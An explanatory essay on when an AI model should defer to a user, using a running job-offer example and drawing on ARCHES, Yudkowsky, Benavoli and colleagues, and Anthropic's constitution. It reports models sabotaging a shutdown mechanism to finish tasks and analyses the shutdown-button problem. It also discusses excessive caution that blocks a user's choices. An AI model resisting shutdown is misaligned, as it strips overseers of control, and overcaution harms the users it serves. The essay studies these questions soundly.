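A simpler reason to leave the decision to Mara is that it is her life. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines deference as leaving certain decisions to people, possibly even when the AI believes it understands better what is right or what they will later prefer. It compares this to the relationship between a doctor and a patient. A doctor who is sure that an operation would help, and that the patient would later be glad of it, still needs the patient's consent.

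An assistant could treat Mara's authority as one value to weigh against others. Suppose making the decision herself is worth 3 points to her. An assistant that was 99% sure of its action would then compare 9.8 points for acting with 12.9 − 10e for deferring, and defer as long as her error rate, e, was below 31%. This reason to defer remains after full updating, but a large enough error rate still outweighs it. If her authority is a right instead, the assistant may not override her for any number of points, so it doesn't need to estimate e.

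The second view seems closer to how we treat competent adults. Yudkowsky took much the same view of friends, and thought a helpful person shouldn't act on a forecast of a friend's wishes unless the friend would readily agree with it. If the friend says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky argued that we predict each other too badly and are too fond of interfering with other people's lives for their own good.

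Yudkowsky did not think the same rule would work for a genie. Suppose Fred asks a genie for something that would kill him, and the genie explains the danger. Fred tells it to stop answering back, and it grants the wish. He didn't regard that as helping Fred, and saw little moral difference between killing someone with a genie and killing them with a bullet. Deference does less harm when the person's instructions can do only limited damage. An assistant that only sends Mara's emails is closer to a friend than one that could do anything she asked, which would be more like a genie.

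Authority also has limits that don't depend on the AI's power. Mara can decide whether to move, but not whether her father goes into a home while he can decide that himself. The toddler in the car doesn't yet have this kind of authority. *ARCHES* gives the example of an AI that runs a city's electrical grid. If the AI shut down because one person told it to, many people might suffer or die.

An assistant can respect a person's authority and still speak up. If it knew where the diamond was and let Fred choose box A without telling him, it would be respecting a decision he had made by mistake. Mara's assistant can tell her that the offer expires tonight, point out what she seems to have overlooked and say what it would do. If she still disagrees, it should do what she says.

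### When neither option is better

Some of Mara's apparent mistakes may come from the way the assistant asks. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a person who finds two options *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Developers who train reward models usually make people choose one of two replies anyway, and this person may choose the other one if asked again later. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this person will look irrational to an AI that assumes any two options can be compared.

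Suppose Mara finds the job and her family incomparable. When the assistant makes her choose, she says "go" on about half the evenings and "stay" on the others. Whichever she "really" prefers, she seems to be wrong about half the time. The assistant therefore mistakes a hard choice for bad judgement and sets e at 0.5. In the original example, deferring is then worth only 1 point, so the assistant acts without her.

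If the assistant had let her say that neither option was better, it would have had no reason to think less of her judgement. It would also have had no ranking of its own to impose, since its goals are supposed to match hers. *Incomplete preferences* can protect deference where greater certainty would undermine it. But they don't determine what the assistant should write to the employer, and an assistant that declared every difficult pair incomparable would never be any help.

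Benavoli and colleagues also discuss what happens when a person tells an AI to stop, building on a result by Elliott Thornley. Thornley showed that an AI discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. It will then try to prevent anyone from pressing the button or try to get it pressed, depending on which it prefers.

Adding points for obedience doesn't reliably solve this. If an AI gets 20 points for stopping when told and 25 for finishing its task, it will finish the task. If stopping is worth 100 points instead, the AI will still finish any task worth more than 100. Benavoli and colleagues propose *lexical priority*. The AI first compares its options by whether they obey an instruction to stop, and considers points only to break ties, so no number of points can justify evading shutdown.

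This solves the problem in theory, but they note that such a preference would be hard to learn from data about people's choices. They also describe experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues on language models from 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put their instructions, than when it was in the user's message. The system prompt is supposed to take precedence, so developers can't assume that a model will prioritize an instruction just because it is there.

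### Yudkowsky's rules for acting

Mara can't direct the assistant while she is asleep or on a plane, and sometimes she may want it to handle something without consulting her. The assistant then has to act even though the range of answers she might give on reflection may never narrow. Yudkowsky proposed rules for this situation for an AI serving all of humankind, but they can be adapted to one person.

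One proposal is that the AI should leave options open. When the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI would wait for them to decide.

Another is to demand more evidence for "do this" than for "don't do that". Spread, muddle and distance should all weaken reasons to act more than they weaken reasons to refrain. His example is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all cheesecake, but it isn't a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with it. If the forecast is wrong, preserving some unwanted cheesecake does less harm than changing how everyone lives for no benefit.

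He thought that when spread and muddle are both high, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. He wanted a failure to be visible and safe. An AI that always produced an answer could hide that it had no good basis for one.

These rules work well when one option is clearly more drastic than the others. If there is a 20% chance that Mara would never forgive herself for leaving her father, the assistant has a good reason not to commit her to a two-year contract while she sleeps. But declining the offer is also final, and there is a 45% chance that she would want the job. The rule "Don't do anything she would deeply regret" counts against accepting, declining and not replying, because the offer lapses without a reply.

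### Four ways to act on a range that won't narrow

The best option is usually a step that Mara can undo, and here the assistant could ask the employer for another week. With the earlier scores, learning the right answer before replying was worth 4.5 points. Suppose a week of thought would lead Mara to the right answer, the employer agrees to half of such requests, and asking loses her 1 point of goodwill. If the employer refuses, the assistant declines tonight, as it would have done without asking. Asking then gains 0.5 × 4.5 − 1 = 1.25 points on average. If Mara would be just as torn after a week, asking only loses her the 1 point.

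A step that looks easy to undo can be much harder to undo in practice. Mara could resign after six months abroad, but by then she might have given up her flat and missed her father's last good summer. The trial might also settle the question by making her someone who likes living there. Asking for a week carries much less of these risks.

If she has to choose, the assistant could look for an option that is acceptable under most of her reflective answers. Suppose an option is acceptable under an answer if it scores at least 60% of the top option's score under that answer. The trial is then acceptable under the career and family answers, which have a combined credence of 80%. Declining is acceptable under the family and father answers, which have a combined credence of 55%, and accepting is acceptable only under the career answer, which has a credence of 45%. So the assistant would ask for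 the trial.

This method is less cautious than choosing the option with the best worst case, because it can choose an option that does badly under one answer. Here that is the father answer, under which the most is at stake. The result also depends on the cut-off. If an option had to score at least 75% as much as the favourite, the trial would no longer be acceptable under the family answer, and declining would win. The method is more useful for ruling out options that almost no version of Mara would accept than for choosing among the rest.

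If Mara is available, the assistant can show her the range instead of choosing for her. An and colleagues suggest explaining what a suggestion is based on rather than giving a bare confidence score such as "I am 72% confident", which is hard to argue with. If the assistant says its suggestion rests mostly on other people's habits, or on three occasions when she agreed to something similar, she can see where it might have gone wrong. They also suggest letting users make simple corrections such as "not true for me" and "only when I am alone".

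Showing Mara the range takes time, and the wording may push her towards one answer. It also won't work for answers at a long distance, because she couldn't understand them. That seems a good reason for the assistant to give such answers little influence. If it can't explain to her why she would want something, she can't check whether it has made a mistake.

For small, recurring decisions, the assistant can rotate among acceptable options. If Mara has no settled preference about the blinds, closing them on alternate afternoons does no harm, and her reactions may show that she cares after all. Rotation is a worse policy if she does have a preference each day and the assistant has evidence of what it is. It also makes the assistant less predictable, which may annoy her more than having the blinds open or closed. Rotation isn't an option for decisions like whether to live abroad, because she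 can't switch back and forth every day.

The assistant also needs a fallback. An and colleagues cite a system for controlling heating and air conditioning that discards actions whose effects are too uncertain and, if no safe action is left, switches to a reliable standard controller. For Mara, the closest equivalent is an instruction she gave in advance, such as "If you can't reach me, ask for more time". She could write a few of these in five minutes, and the assistant would then be acting on her authority instead of its own guesses.

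### Waiting is also a choice

In the off-switch game, doing nothing has a value of 0. This zero point is a convention, but it makes inaction look neutral. If Mara would put her career first on reflection, letting the offer lapse leaves her 10 points worse off than accepting it, the same loss as if the assistant had declined it.

Deferring also takes time, and she may not reply. In the original example, suppose she errs 10% of the time. Deferring is then worth 5 points if she answers and 0 if she doesn't, because nothing happens. Going ahead is worth 2, so deferring is better only if the chance of no reply is below 60%. The chance may be higher than that if the AI messages her at midnight about an offer that expires at one.

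The effects of caution also add up over a lifetime. Suppose Mara gets ten offers over the years, each with a 60% chance that she would want to accept it on reflection. An assistant that handled the offers for her and required 80% confidence before changing her life would decline all ten, though she would probably have wanted about six. Each refusal might look sensible, but together they would keep her in the life she happened to have when she started using the assistant.

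In the same essay, Yudkowsky worried that his rules about how much agreement an AI needs before it acts could make it too hard to move on from whatever its programmers had first set up. He therefore made them optional, saying the AI's starting rules should include them only if they didn't cause that problem.

Reversing the case can reveal a bias towards the status quo. Suppose Mara already lived abroad and had a job offer near her parents that expired tonight. If the assistant would now advise her to stay abroad, with the same credences and scores, it is giving weight to where she already lives. That may be partly justified, because moving is expensive and people build their lives around where they live. But the assistant should include those reasons in the scores, where Mara can see them and disagree, because adding a general preference for the status quo would count them twice.

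### What does Anthropic tell Claude?

Anthropic has published a long document, *Claude's Constitution*, that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, and it also uses the document to train them. It announced the current version in January 2026 in *Claude's new constitution*. Askell and Carlsmith wrote much of the text, and Carlsmith is the philosopher whose doubts about idealized values came up earlier.

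On decisions like Mara's, they mostly favor the user's authority. Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If someone wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should try to fix it their way. If someone plans a legal but very dangerous activity, or a risky personal venture, Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs.

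Claude should still consider a user's long-term flourishing as well as what they want right now. Users can rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, so someone who asks for code doesn't have to learn to write it. But Askell and Carlsmith also warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but no more often than a simple task requires.

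They treat moral uncertainty as a matter of good judgement rather than a formula. Claude should try to have well-calibrated uncertainty about ethical theories and take intuitions seriously as evidence even when nobody can systematize them. This advice doesn't include a rule for weighing conflicting answers, such as averaging scores or bargaining, so a developer who wanted Claude to weigh Mara's answers in a particular way would have to add one.

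They are more specific about what Claude should do when it thinks it should depart from the wishes of users or operators (businesses that build products on Claude). It should choose the most cautious action available, such as raising concerns or declining to continue, preferably before starting the task. A surgeon with doubts should likewise decline to operate rather than stop halfway. Their reasons are that Claude often lacks context, can't always check claims or take time to reflect, and may talk itself into something through a series of plausible steps, and that its mistakes can repeat across many conversations.

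Claude's approach to human oversight avoids the problem of fully updated deference because it doesn't rely on uncertainty. Claude shouldn't undermine legitimate efforts to oversee and correct AI, for example by resisting an instruction to stop, even if it is confident in its reasoning. The argument is that training is imperfect, so Claude's confidence may itself be the result of a mistake. This reason still applies after Claude has learned more about what people want. But the rule covers oversight by Anthropic and other appropriate people, and doesn't require Claude to do whatever a user says.

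Askell and Carlsmith recognize that caution has downsides too, and write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially" safe. If Mara were on a plane, an assistant following this advice would probably ask the employer for more time and tell her what it had done when she landed. If the employer refused, parts of the advice would conflict. Letting the offer lapse would be the more conventional choice for an assistant, but the assistant would still be making the decision without her.
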